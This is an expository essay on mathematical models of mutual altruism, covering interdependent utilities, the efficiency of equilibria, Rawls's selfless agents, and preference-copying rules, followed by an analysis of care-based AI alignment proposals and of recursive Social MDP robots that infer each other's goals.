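When both limits hold, each generation's weights in the new units sum to at most some fraction below one, the same fraction for every generation. Each round of reassessment then reduces the largest error, in those units, to at most that fraction of what it was. With weights of 0.2 and 0.6, the fraction was 0.8. When α and β are the same for everyone, Bergstrom's condition holds exactly when α + β is below one.

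The condition also allows some generations to care a great deal about their children. Suppose devoted generations, who put a weight of 1.2 on their children, alternate with less devoted ones, who put a weight of 0.3 on theirs. With a d of 2 for the devoted generations and 1 for the others, both rescaled weights are 0.6, so the family meets the condition.

Bergstrom treated the infinite matrix as a limit of finite ones. With weights of 0.2 and 0.6, the middle generation's weight on itself is 1.316 in a line of three generations, 1.375 in a line of five and 1.385 in a line of seven, and it approaches 1.387 as the line grows. Shinotsuka instead treats the matrix as an operation that turns one bounded list of utilities into another, which makes the role of boundedness explicit from the start.

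### Feelings that are not proportional

In 1989, Hori and Kanaya extended two-sided altruism by letting each generation's utility be any function of its own consumption and the total utilities of its parents and children, not only a sum.

Shinotsuka goes further and lets each generation respond in its own way to all the others. One theorem gives a unique solution if the responses are continuous and there is a number δ below one, the same for every generation, such that a generation's utility changes by at most δ when no other generation's utility changes by more than one unit. To keep total utilities bounded, the theorem also assumes that when all other generations are at the same given level, a generation's own total stays within limits that don't depend on the generation or on what it consumes. The proof applies the contraction argument for finite groups to bounded lists.

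Another of Shinotsuka's theorems drops the limit on the strength of altruism. It requires that each generation's total utility rise with its own consumption and never fall when others are happier. For any given consumption, that total must also stay within fixed limits, however happy or unhappy others are. A solution then exists, but there may be several. For example, suppose nobody gets any private payoff and each generation responds to its children's total utility with the S-shaped curve of the earlier couple. All generations can then share a total utility of 0, ½ or 2, and all three solutions are bounded.

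## Players in a game who care about each other's utility

Up to now, most of the people in these equations have had their private payoffs handed to them. Suppose instead that Romeo and Juliet cook in separate kitchens, from separate larders, and each chooses a dish. Romeo's dish determines his own private payoff, and it affects Juliet only through how happy he is. In general form, his total utility is

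U₁ = f₁(x₁, U₂)

where x₁ is his action, and hers is f₂(x₂, U₁). If these equations have one solution for every pair of dishes, Romeo and Juliet are playing an ordinary game, in which the players' actions together determine everyone's utility.

A combination of actions is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can raise their own total utility by changing only their own action. It is *Pareto optimal* if no other combination makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In most games with side effects, some equilibria are not Pareto optimal. Ray and Vohra proved that in games like this one, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal.

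Their theorem has three conditions. First, each player's utility depends only on that player's own action and the other players' total utilities. Second, this utility is continuous, so a slight change in the others' utilities never makes it jump. Third, the equations are coherent, meaning that they are bounded and have exactly one solution for every choice of actions. They must be coherent both for the whole group and for every part of it when the other people's utilities are held fixed. If all three conditions hold, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, whether the players love each other, hate each other, or feel differently at different levels of happiness.

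This is easy to see when the weights are fixed and positive. If Romeo's weight on Juliet is 0.8 and hers on him is 0.5, his total utility is (v₁ + 0.8v₂)/0.6. He can't affect v₂, so he cooks his favorite dish, and Juliet likewise cooks hers. Any other pair of dishes would lower at least one private payoff and raise neither, so both of them would be less happy.

Love also removes all conflict from such a game. Given any two combinations of actions, if each person uses the action from whichever combination leaves that person happier, everyone is at least as happy as in either one. So no two people can have different favourite combinations. They can't quarrel over who gets the larger share of dinner, for example, because this game has no common dish to share.

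When players dislike each other, some Pareto optimal outcomes are not equilibria. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, two people put a weight of −½ on each other's utility, and both reach a total utility of 1 at the equilibrium. If the first person makes the worst choice available, the totals become 0.5 and 1.25. This outcome is also Pareto optimal, because the second person benefits from the first's sacrifice and would be worse off if it were undone.

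The players need not have feelings. Ray and Vohra apply the theorem to a 1989 model of industrialisation by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in which each firm's profit becomes income that people spend on every firm's goods. Firms in this model don't get stuck waiting for each other to modernise first, because a firm helps the others only by making a profit. If modernising alone would lose money, it would reduce everyone's income, and modernising together would lose money too.

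Ray and Vohra conclude from this that a common objection to letting people do as they please fails if people affect others only through their own well-being. The objection is that the side effects of people's actions can leave everyone worse off.

### The proof for two players

Suppose Romeo and Juliet are at an equilibrium with totals of 5 and 5, but some other pair of dishes would give them 8 and 8. The proof shows that the equations for the new dishes would then have two solutions, which coherence rules out.

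Suppose Romeo alone switches to his new dish and Juliet's total stays at 5. Ray and Vohra call the switch "naively profitable" if it raises his total on this assumption. The assumption is usually false, since her total responds to his, but we can still use it to tell whether he gains by switching. Suppose he would get 6 on this assumption. Now try various totals for him, let Juliet's total respond to each, and recalculate his from hers. If we start with 5, she stays at 5 and he gets 6, which is higher than the total we tried. If we start with a large enough number, he gets less than that number, because utilities are bounded. By continuity, there is a number above 5 at which he gets exactly that number, and this is a solution. Since there is only one solution, switching really would bring him more than 5, so he would not have been at an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, then, his new dish gives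 him at most 5 when Juliet is at 5, and the same holds for her.

When both new dishes are on the table and both totals start at 5, neither total is above 5 after one round. If the two people love each other, a fall in one total never raises the other, so later rounds can't raise either total. The totals are bounded, so they settle at a solution where neither is above 5. But totals of 8 and 8 also solve the equations for the same dishes, and coherence allows only one solution.

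Hatred leads to a contradiction sooner. If Juliet hates Romeo, her new dish gives her at most 5 when he is at 5, and no more than that when he is at 8, so they can't both be at 8. If feelings change sign along the way, we need to graph Romeo's total as a function of Juliet's and hers as a function of his. The two curves cross where both totals are 8, and the limits already found force them to cross a second time.

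With three or more players, the new actions may have no second solution. Ray and Vohra instead fix the totals of some players and show that any counterexample would produce another in a smaller group. Repeating this step would eventually produce a counterexample with one player, which is impossible. The argument requires every subgroup to be coherent. In their three-player example, the whole group is coherent but one pair is not, and an equilibrium gives the players 0.95, 0.5 and about 0.26, although other actions would give each of them 1.

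Boundedness also matters. Hatfield's and McCoy's total utilities each fell as they drank more whiskey themselves, so if each can drink up to one unit, the only equilibrium is for both to abstain, which gives each a total utility of 0. If both drank the full unit, each would have a total utility of 1/3.

### Strong feelings on one side

A couple with weights of 2 and ¼ fails the boundedness test in those units but passes it in some others. Heifetz and colleagues prove that equilibria are Pareto optimal for all such couples, and more generally whenever the utility functions are smooth and I − J is a P-matrix at every level of utility, which means that for any shift in utilities, at least one person doesn't reinforce it. In their equilibrium, each player chooses the best action while taking the others' total utilities as given, and those totals satisfy the equations, so the equations don't need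 to have a solution for every combination of actions.

When the weights are fixed, the proof is short. At an equilibrium, everyone has the highest private payoff they can get. Suppose another combination of actions makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Since it can't raise any private payoff, any gain in a person's total utility must come entirely from their pleasure or displeasure at other people's gains. But under the P-matrix condition, at least one person gains more than other people's gains contribute to their utility. The rest would have to come from a higher private payoff, which is impossible.

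Heifetz and colleagues point out that neither theorem implies the other. Their theorem assumes smooth utility functions, which Ray and Vohra's does not, but it allows feelings that coherence excludes.

With fixed weights, players don't have to predict what others will do, because the action with the highest private payoff is always best. This is only approximately true when a player's feelings depend on their own action. In one of Heifetz and colleagues' examples, the first player's utility is x(1 − x) − 2xU₂, so a larger x brings more spite, and the second player's is y(1 − y) + yU₁/8. The equilibrium is at x = 0.246 and y = 0.504. If the second player moved to y = 0.6, the first player's best choice would rise only to x = 0.255.

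### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

If these numbers are total utilities, the game looks like a counterexample to the theorem, because it can take the required form. A cooperator's total has to be 3 when the other player's is 3, and 0 when the other's is 5. A defector's has to be 5 when the other's is 0, and 1 when the other's is 1. Any two curves through these points, one for each action, reproduce the game. Ray and Vohra show that nearly every game with continuous payoffs can be written this way. The main requirement is that any change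 in other people's actions that affects one player also affects someone else, so that the first player has a change in another person's utility to respond to.

But with continuous curves, the equations can't be coherent. If they were, a player who switched from mutual defection to cooperation while the other stayed at 1 would get at most 1, by the first step of the proof. Because the curves are bounded, a cooperator is better off than the other player when the other's total is very low. The two totals must therefore be equal at some level no higher than 1, and two cooperators could both be at that level or both be at 3. For example, suppose a cooperator gets 0 when the other's total is 1 or less, and the cooperator's total rises in a straight line to 3 when the other's is 3, then falls back to 0 when the other's is 5. Two cooperators can then both be at 3 or both be at 0.

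Ray and Vohra also construct a version that is coherent but not continuous, for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A defector's total is 6 minus twice the other's total when the other's is at most 3, and 3 when it is higher, so it jumps from 0 to 3 as the other's total passes 3. A cooperator's total has a similar jump at 4.5. The jumps skip over the points where extra solutions would otherwise appear, but they also make the naive test unreliable. At mutual defection, where both totals are 2, a player who expected the other's total to stay at 2 would expect 5 from cooperating but would actually get 1.

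The theorem is therefore no evidence that equilibria are usually efficient, and Ray and Vohra don't claim that it is. Coherence is a reasonable requirement if people respond only to each other's happiness. It is a much stronger requirement if the game's payoffs came from somewhere else and were then rewritten in terms of feelings. No plausible feeling would make a defector's happiness jump by 3 when the other player's happiness passes 3.

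### When actions affect others directly

A more natural way to add feelings to the prisoner's dilemma is to treat 5, 3, 1 and 0 as private payoffs and let the players care about each other's total utility. Romeo's private payoff then depends on Juliet's action as well as his own, so the theorem doesn't apply, even if the feelings are well behaved. If each gives the other's total utility a weight of 0.2, both defect and end up with 1.25 each, whereas cooperating would have given them 3.75 each.

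Stronger feelings can lead Romeo to cooperate. He ranks outcomes by v₁ + av₂, as he did when dividing spaghetti. If Juliet cooperates, cooperating gives him 3 + 3a and defecting gives him 5, so he cooperates if a is above two thirds. If she defects, cooperating gives him 5a and defecting gives him 1 + a, so he cooperates if a is above one quarter.

| Romeo's weight on Juliet | If she cooperates | If she defects |
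|---|---|---|
| Below ¼ | He defects | He defects |
| Between ¼ and ⅔ | He defects | He cooperates |
| Above ⅔ | He cooperates | He cooperates |

In the middle row, he would give up 1 to bring her 4, but not 2 to bring her 3. If both have weights of ½, one cooperates and the other defects, and the cooperator's total is about 3.3 and the defector's about 6.7.

Juliet's weight on Romeo doesn't appear in the table. Once his own weight exceeds two thirds, he cooperates even if she is selfish and defects. Jamison makes this point in general, disputing Julio Rotemberg's 1994 claim that either player cooperates only if both are altruistic. As with the dinner, Juliet's feelings matter only if each player's two weights have to add up to one. To cooperate, Romeo would then need to put a weight of more than 0.4 on a selfish Juliet, but more than two thirds on a Juliet as altruistic as himself.

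Spite can make mutual defection Pareto optimal. If Romeo puts a weight of −2 on the utility of a selfish Juliet, his own utility is −1 when both defect and −3 when both cooperate, so he prefers mutual defection. Jamison describes a similar pair, in which one player is so unhappy with mutual defection that the other enjoys it.

More altruism doesn't always help. Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, uses a simple game to show that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish people don't have. For example, suppose two students share a room, and each chooses to study with music or in silence. Music is worth 3 to whoever chooses it. Silence is worth 2 if the other student is also silent, but 0 if the other plays music. Selfish students both play music and get 3 each. If both are silent, a student who switches to music gains 1 and costs the other 2. If each gives the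 other a weight above one half, neither wants to switch, so silence becomes a second equilibrium, in which both get 2 instead of 3.

Corts also shows that moderate altruism can lower total welfare without any such coordination problem. Suppose Ann decides whether to lend Ben her car, and at the same time Ben decides whether to plan a short errand or a long trip. Their private payoffs (Ann / Ben) might be as follows.

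| | Ben plans an errand | Ben plans a long trip |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps the car | 10 / 3 | 10 / −8 |
| Ann lends the car | 9 / 6 | 2 / 10 |

If both are selfish, Ann keeps the car and Ben takes the bus on his errand, for a combined payoff of 13. If each puts a weight of ½ on the other, Ann lends the car whatever Ben plans, and Ben takes advantage of this by planning the long trip. The combined payoff falls to 12. With weights above 4/7, Ben would care enough about Ann to plan only the errand, and the combined payoff would rise to 15.

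### A fixed supply of spaghetti

People can also affect each other directly by using up something they both need. Heifetz and colleagues show this with a market in which Romeo and Juliet each start with one helping of spaghetti and some money. Each private payoff is the square root of the helpings eaten, plus the money left over. Romeo's weight on Juliet is 2 and hers on him is ¼, so

U₁ = 2v₁ + 4v₂

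U₂ = ½v₁ + 2v₂

Each can buy or sell spaghetti at the market price, taking the other's purchases as given. At the equilibrium price of ½ (the paper prints 1), neither wants to trade, so each eats one helping. Excluding money, their totals are 6 and 2.5.

A planner who maximises the sum of the two totals would give Romeo about 0.30 helpings of spaghetti and Juliet 1.70. That sum puts a weight of 2.5 on v₁ and 6 on v₂, so the square root of Romeo's share should be 2.5/6 of the square root of Juliet's. Their totals rise to about 6.31 and 2.88 (Heifetz and colleagues print 6.28 and 2.87, which appears to be a slip). Both are better off than in the market equilibrium, so that equilibrium was not Pareto optimal, even though the product of the weights they put on each other's totals is only ½.

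If Romeo and Juliet had each cooked from a separate larder, both would have been as happy as possible by looking after themselves. But they have only two helpings between them, so Juliet can eat more only if Romeo eats less. As Heifetz and colleagues put it, feasibility "imposes a joint restriction on individual actions". Romeo would gladly give Juliet some of his spaghetti, but in the market he can only buy and sell for himself. Prices solve the problem of limited supply for selfish people, because whoever eats more pays for what others lose, but no price makes up for Romeo's inability to raise Juliet's share.

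If both weights are below one, the market equilibrium in this example is Pareto optimal, because neither person would rather see a unit of money or an equal share of the spaghetti go to the other. Heifetz and colleagues leave open which economies of this kind have efficient equilibria.

Pearce (2008), in *Nonpaternalistic sympathy and the inefficiency of consistent intertemporal plans*, a paper that dates from 1983, studies generations that draw on the same limited supply one after another. Heifetz and colleagues report Pearce's result that the outcome is in general not Pareto optimal, even if all the generations wish each other well and foresee what the later ones will do.

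A family of three shows how this can happen. Ann eats first from a cake of 100 forkfuls, then her son Ben, then his daughter Cleo. Each person's private payoff is the square root of the forkfuls they eat. With the earlier weights of 0.4 on a child's total utility and 0.2 on a grandchild's, Ann values Cleo's payoff 0.9 times as much as Ben's, while Ben values it only 0.4 times as much as his own. He therefore eats about 86% of whatever Ann leaves. Knowing this, Ann does best to eat 79.7 forkfuls, which leaves 17.5 for Ben and 2.8 for Cleo.

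If 5 of Ann's forkfuls went straight to Cleo, all three would be better off. Their totals would rise from 11.2, 4.9 and 1.7 to 11.3, 5.3 and 2.8. But Ann can't arrange this, because if she left 5 more forkfuls, Ben would pass on only 0.7 of them. If each generation cared only about its children, Ben would divide the rest of the cake just as Ann wished, and no such improvement would be possible.

The disagreement between Ann and Ben does harm only because they share a cake. If Ann, Ben and Cleo each had their own cake, each would eat all of it, and Ann would have no reason to mind how Ben weighs Cleo's happiness against his own. Heifetz (2023), in *The non-dismal science of intergenerational affective interactions*, proves that if generations care about each other's wellbeing rather than each other's choices, and none of them affects what later ones can choose, the path they follow by reasoning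 backward from the last generation is efficient.

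## Agents that want only what the others want

Most of the people in these equations benefit from something besides other people's happiness, but Rawls (1971) considers what would happen if nobody did. *A Theory of Justice* asks which principles of justice people would agree on if they didn't know what place in society they would have. Section 30 asks whether those people could be perfect altruists, whose desires match the approvals of an impartial spectator who sympathises with everyone. Such people would want the greatest total happiness, but a perfect altruist can get what he wants only if someone else has desires that aren't about other people's desires, which Rawls calls "independent, or first-order". If everyone votes to do whatever everyone else wants to do, "nothing gets settled; in fact, there is nothing to decide".

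### When nobody has a stake

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are choosing a restaurant, and none of them gets anything from the meal except through the others. Each one's total utility is the average of the other two's. With no private payoffs, U = v + AU becomes

U = AU

where every row of A sums to one. The equations hold with all three people at 0, at 5 or at any other common level. The same levels work for every restaurant, because nothing in the equations refers to the restaurant. So there are infinitely many solutions, and they don't rank any restaurant above another.

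Repeated reassessment does lead these three to a particular level, but the restaurant doesn't affect it. If they arrive at 0, 6 and 12, they move to 9, 6 and 3, then to 4.5, 6 and 7.5. They eventually settle at 6, the average of the moods they arrived in. A couple who started at 4 and 10 would never settle, because they would swap levels every round.

Weaker feelings don't help. If each of the three puts a weight of 0.4 on each of the others, the equations have exactly one solution and the rounds converge to it, but everyone's utility in that solution is 0 whatever they eat. Convergence ensures that private payoffs determine total utilities, and these three people have no private payoffs.

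### One stake is enough

Rawls's remark suggests fixing this by giving at least one agent a first-order desire. Let agent i's weights, including the weight pᵢ on its own private payoff, be nonnegative and again sum to one. An agent has a stake if pᵢ > 0 and is selfless if pᵢ = 0.

A finite group then has exactly one solution for any private payoffs if, and only if, every selfless agent is connected to an agent with a stake by a chain in which each agent cares about the next. (This is also the condition under which a chain of caring was certain to stop somewhere.)

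To prove the first half, suppose that every selfless agent is connected to a stake, but that the same private payoffs allow two solutions. Let M be the largest gap between the two solutions for any agent. The private payoffs are the same in both, so agent i's gap comes only from the gaps of the agents it cares about, and is at most (1 − pᵢ)M. If M is above zero, an agent whose gap is M must be selfless. Everyone it cares about must also have a gap of M, because a single smaller gap would bring the average below M. The same is true of the agents they care about, and so on along every chain. But one chain reaches an agent with a stake, whose gap must be smaller than M. So M must be zero, and the two solutions are the same. A solution exists, because n linear equations in n unknowns have one whenever they can't have two.

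The other half of the proof starts with all the agents who are not connected to a stake. They care only about one another, since caring about anyone else would connect them to a stake. Their weights on one another therefore sum to one, and their equations hold whenever they all have the same utility, whatever its level. For each such level, the rest of the group has one solution by the first half of the proof, so the whole group has infinitely many.

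Suppose that Ann has a stake of p in the choice of restaurant and that Ben and Cleo are selfless. If Ann's private payoff is v, the equations are

U₁ = pv + (1 − p)(U₂ + U₃)/2

U₂ = (U₁ + U₃)/2

U₃ = (U₁ + U₂)/2

The last two equations can hold only if all three totals are equal, and the first then becomes pU₁ = pv. So whether Ann's stake is 1 or 0.001, all three totals equal v, and everyone ranks restaurants by what she gets from them.

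A smaller stake makes reassessment slower. With p = ½ and v = 12, if all three start at 0, after five rounds Ann is at 9 and the others are at about 7.1. In the long run, each round multiplies the remaining error by (1 + √(9 − 8p))/4.

| Ann's stake (p) | Share of the error left after each round | Rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.809 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.966 | 20 |
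| 0.01 | 0.9967 | 207 |
| 0.001 | 0.99967 | 2,079 |

With no stake, the share is 1 and the error never shrinks.

The size of a stake also matters once a second person has one. If Ann has a stake of 0.01 and nobody else has any, her payoff gets all the weight in everyone's total. If Ben also has a stake of 0.01, each of their payoffs gets about half. Among nearly selfless agents, even a tiny private interest can carry a lot of weight.

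Rawls thinks a problem of justice arises only when at least two people want something other than what everyone else wants. If only Ann's payoff matters, nobody disagrees, so there is no such problem. When two people's wants conflict, being selfless doesn't tell Cleo whose side to take. Rawls calls love and benevolence second-order notions because they aim at a good that the loved person already has. He writes that benevolence is "at sea" when the goods of different people conflict. The equations resolve such conflicts with weights, which someone has to choose.

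### Adopting and reversing preferences

The problem arises even when agents only rank options, without measuring happiness in numbers. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) describes a parent by a preference function, a rule that turns any ranking a child might have into a ranking for the parent. A conformist parent adopts the child's ranking, and a contrarian reverses it. Parents may also have core preferences, which determine how they rank two options whenever the child is indifferent between them.

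A conformist's core preference, the one they would have if left alone, is indifference between all options. Dziewulski and Woźny call one parent more altruistic than another if the child always likes the first parent's choices at least as much as the second's. They prove that the conformist is more altruistic than any other parent.

In their model only the parent responds to the other person, and they leave the two-sided case for future research. But the simplest two-sided cases are easy to work out. If Romeo and Juliet are both conformists, any ranking is consistent as long as they share it. They could both prefer pasta to pizza or both prefer pizza to pasta, and their conformity doesn't determine which, as in Rawls's vote.

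If Romeo conforms and Juliet reverses, his ranking has to be both the same as hers and the opposite of it. Whenever he ranks pasta at least as high as pizza, he must also rank pizza at least as high as pasta. This is only consistent if both are indifferent between all dishes. They wouldn't become indifferent by adjusting to each other, though. If Juliet prefers pasta, Romeo comes to prefer pasta, so she switches to pizza, he follows, and so on.

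If two agents each want the opposite of what the other wants, any pair of opposite rankings is consistent. Dziewulski and Woźny point out that reversing a ranking twice is the same as conforming to it, much as two people who hate each other put negative weights on each other's utility, and the product of those weights is positive.

Core preferences can play the same role as a stake. Suppose Romeo conforms and Juliet is an altruist with core preferences. In Dziewulski and Woźny's definition, whenever her core preferences and Romeo's ranking agree about two options, she agrees too. Romeo copies Juliet's ranking, so they can share a ranking only if her rule for responding to his ranking leaves it unchanged. Suppose also that the options are bundles of infinitely divisible goods, that nobody ever minds having more, and that Juliet's core preferences always favour more. Dziewulski and Woźny prove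 that her core preferences are then the only ranking her rule leaves unchanged. Any other ranking would treat two bundles as equal that her core preferences rank differently, and her rule would break the tie. Romeo therefore ends up with Juliet's core preferences, as Ben and Cleo ended up with Ann's payoff.

They prove that, with a finite menu, applying an altruist's rule repeatedly always leads to a ranking that the rule leaves unchanged, but there may be several such rankings. Suppose there are only two dishes, Juliet's core preference is for pasta, and Romeo copies her ranking. Under one version of their weighted Borda rule, which is named after a voting method, Juliet gives each dish 2 points for first place and 1 for second in her core ranking, then adds twice the points it gets in Romeo's ranking. If Romeo starts out preferring pizza, it gets 1 + 4 = 5 points and pasta gets 2 + 2 =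 4. Juliet then prefers pizza too, so they settle on it, although the only independent preference either of them has is for pasta. In the equations, even a stake of 0.001 eventually prevails, because every round moves the totals a little. A ranking of two dishes either reverses or stays the same, so Juliet's preference for pasta has no small effects that could add up over the rounds.

Dziewulski and Woźny use rankings because results can depend on which utility numbers represent a ranking. In their example, a child prefers option 0 to option 1, while the parent gets a payoff of 1 from option 1 and nothing from option 0. The parent adds the child's utility to this payoff. Suppose the child's utility from option 0 is 0. The parent chooses option 1 if the child's utility from it is −½, but chooses option 0 if that utility is −2, even though both numbers represent the same ranking. Dziewulski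 and Woźny conclude that models which put one person's utility directly into another's are ill-defined.

These models avoid this problem by assuming a common scale, as Ann and Ben's equations did, but that assumption needs justification. Two of the results above don't depend on a common scale. A conformist ends up with the same ranking whichever numbers represent it, and changing the units never turns a positive weight into zero, so it can't break a chain that connects a selfless agent to a stake.

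### AI driven by care for others

Some proposals for AI come close to describing a selfless agent. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) recommends the Bodhisattva vow as a design principle for intelligent systems. In Mahayana Buddhism, this is a vow to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. Doctor and colleagues define stress as the gap between an agent's current state and its best one, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and seek its relief. Simple agents relieve their own stress. They become more intelligent as they start to sense and relieve the stress of others too.

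Doctor and colleagues call the Bodhisattva's drive "wholly other-directed", which suggests a stake of zero. But they also describe a Bodhisattva as an agent that stops giving its own self special attention and cares for all individuals alike, presumably including itself, which would give it a small stake. They give no equations that would settle this. One section is presented as a step toward a mathematical representation, but the formalism consists of diagrams called light cones, which show how far an agent's concerns extend in space and time. The diagrams don't show how much weight each being gets, or whether an agent cares only about the stress in others' own lives or also about the stress they feel on behalf of others.

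A Bodhisattva among ordinary beings always has something to do, because those beings have needs of their own, but two Bodhisattvas that attend only to each other might not. Doctor and colleagues describe systems that signal their stress to each other, prompting each other to relieve it, and suggest building artificial "Bodhisattva agents" on such exchanges. If each system's only stress comes from the other, the two are in the same position as Rawls's voters. To avoid this, at least one of them has to be connected to a being with needs of its own.

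Doctor and colleagues compare the Bodhisattva with Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, who also wants nothing for himself and only tries to keep others from awakening, which makes him roughly a contrarian. They consider him less intelligent than the Bodhisattva because he merely wants to preserve the status quo. But he needs other beings with something at stake as much as the Bodhisattva does. Doctor and colleagues also say that an agent's goals cease to exist if its care extends to every possible state. It isn't clear how this fits with their diagram of the Bodhisattva, whose care has no limits.

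Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, make "boundless care" one of four Buddhist principles to build into AI. They expect an AI that understands interdependence to put everyone's wellbeing first, because its own wellbeing and goals are continuous with everyone's wellbeing and depend on it. Whether this gives the AI a stake of its own depends on what its wellbeing consists of. If its wellbeing requires working hardware, for example, the AI has a private payoff. But the researchers also want the AI to see no fundamental line between its own wellbeing and that of humans, society and ecosystems. If its wellbeing is nothing more than theirs, the AI is selfless in the sense used here.

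Laukkonen and colleagues do give equations from active inference, a theory in which agents act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they observe. Their equation for loosening the boundary between self and other changes how confident the agent is that its surroundings contribute to what it senses. This affects what the agent believes about itself but puts no weight on anyone's welfare.

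*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) suggests a rule closer to conformism, under which an AI acts in compliance with the other agent's preferences. The rule is a safeguard for an AI that infers how other agents see the world and how well off they are, since a hostile AI could use that knowledge against them. If two AIs followed only this rule, and only toward each other, neither would have any preferences for the other to comply with.

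In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. Each agent values an action at (1 − λ) times its own expected payoff plus λ times the other player's. The paper calls an agent with λ = 1 purely altruistic. Two such agents can decide easily, because cooperating always gives the other player more. Each agent still has a private payoff for the other to care about, even though it ignores that payoff in its own choices.

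If they cared about each other's total utilities, the first agent's equation would be U₁ = (1 − λ)v₁ + λU₂. With the same λ for both agents, the solution is

U₁ = (v₁ + λv₂)/(1 + λ)

as long as λ is below one. As λ approaches 1, each agent comes to value the two payoffs equally, and at exactly 1 the equations no longer determine anything. Under Albarracin and colleagues' rule, an agent already values the payoffs equally at λ = ½, and above that it puts the other player first.

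In one set of simulations, strong mutual concern supports lasting cooperation, but if one agent cares much more than the other, its partner systematically exploits it. Caring about the partner's total utility wouldn't protect the more caring agent from an entirely selfish partner, because a selfish agent's total utility is just its private payoff.

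## Robots that estimate each other's rewards

Romeo could read Juliet's gauge, but a robot meant to help another robot has to infer from the other's movements what it is trying to do and whether it is trying to help in return. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that does this.

### Caring to a fixed depth

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a task by its possible states, the actions available, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. An agent solves it by finding the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that brings the most reward over time.

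A Social MDP gives each robot a physical goal, such as getting a watering can to a tree, and a social goal, which concerns the other robot's reward. The social goal could be any function of that reward, but Tejwani and colleagues use a fixed weight. In present notation, robot 1's reward at level l is

R₁(l) = v₁ + a₁₂R₂(l − 1)

The private payoff v₁ is the first robot's progress toward its physical goal minus a penalty for its action. R₂(l − 1) is its estimate of the second robot's reward one level down. A positive weight on this estimate makes the first robot help the second, and a negative weight makes it hinder the second.

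Rewards below level 0 count as zero, so a level 0 robot pursues only its physical goal. A level 1 robot cares about its partner's physical goal and assumes its partner has no social goal. A level 2 robot treats its partner as a level 1 robot, which may be trying to help or hinder it. Each level adds one round of caring, and an unlimited number of levels would reproduce the equations for Romeo and Juliet.

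The robots can see each other's positions but not each other's goals. Each starts by treating all the possible goals and weights as equally likely. After every move, it compares the move with what a partner with each combination of goal and weight would have done, and shifts its estimates toward the combinations that fit. To predict those moves, it has to solve the partner's planning problem one level down. The level therefore determines both what a robot values and what it expects its partner to do.

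### Watering a tree

The test world is a 10-by-10 grid with a yellow robot, a red robot, a flower, a tree, a yellow watering can and a red one. The yellow robot loses little reward by moving the yellow can but a lot by moving the red one. Tejwani and colleagues used every combination of seven possible weights for each robot (−2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2), once with the same physical goal for both robots and once with different goals, for a total of 98 scenarios.

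In one of them, the yellow robot wants to water the tree and the red robot, with a weight of 2, wants to help. The red robot starts moving the yellow can toward the tree. At level 1, the yellow robot doesn't recognise this as help and follows the red one around. At level 2, it works out where the red robot is heading and goes straight to where they can meet.

In another scenario, the red robot has a weight of −1, so it tries to hinder the yellow robot. A level 1 yellow robot keeps trying to move the yellow can, and the red robot keeps stopping it. A level 2 yellow robot predicts that this would go on forever and moves the red can instead, although that can is harder to move.

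An agent loses this much by ignoring that its partner's reward also depends on the agent's, regardless of how much weight the agent gives its partner's reward. If the yellow robot gave no weight to the red robot's reward, its own reward would be the same at every level, but it would still need level 2 to predict whether the red robot would help or obstruct it.

Twelve people watched 196 videos, covering each scenario at levels 1 and 2, and rated how much the robots seemed to care about their own tasks and about each other. The model made the same estimates. Their correlation with the human ratings was 0.89 for social goals and 0.78 for physical ones according to the paper's text, but 0.83 and 0.74 according to a table in the same paper. The text gives correlations of 0.81 and 0.72 for an earlier model, which infers goals by assuming that agents plan efficiently. A model based on visual cues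 had correlations of 0.23 and 0.08.

The Social MDP's modest lead over the earlier planning model came mainly from the level 2 robots. Part of that lead was to be expected, because the Social MDP had generated the behaviour that all the models were tested on. The ratings better support the simpler claim that people recognise the help and hindrance the weights are supposed to produce.

### What stopping early does to the weights

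Suppose two robots each give the other's reward a weight of 0.5, and each has estimated the other's weight correctly. At every level, each robot's reward is then a weighted sum of the two private payoffs.

| Level | Weight on own payoff | Weight on partner's payoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.313 | 0.625 | 0.476 |
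| No limit | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

The weights climb steadily toward their final values, but the ratio of the partner's weight to the robot's own is exactly right at odd levels and too low at even ones. This ratio determines how much the robot would give up for its partner. A level 2 robot counts the pleasure its partner takes in the robot's success, which adds 0.25 to the weight on itself, but it leaves out the matching addition to its partner's weight. It is therefore slightly more selfish than a level 1 robot, which thinks its partner cares about nobody yet makes the same trade-offs as a robot that follows the regress forever.

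At level 2 the ratio is a/(1 + ab), where a is the robot's weight on its partner and b is its partner's weight on it. In the endless regress, b has no effect on the ratio, but here, oddly, a higher b lowers it. A robot with a weight of 0.5 would give up 0.33 units of its own reward to gain one unit for a partner that helps it with a weight of 1, but a whole unit for a partner that hinders it with a weight of −1.

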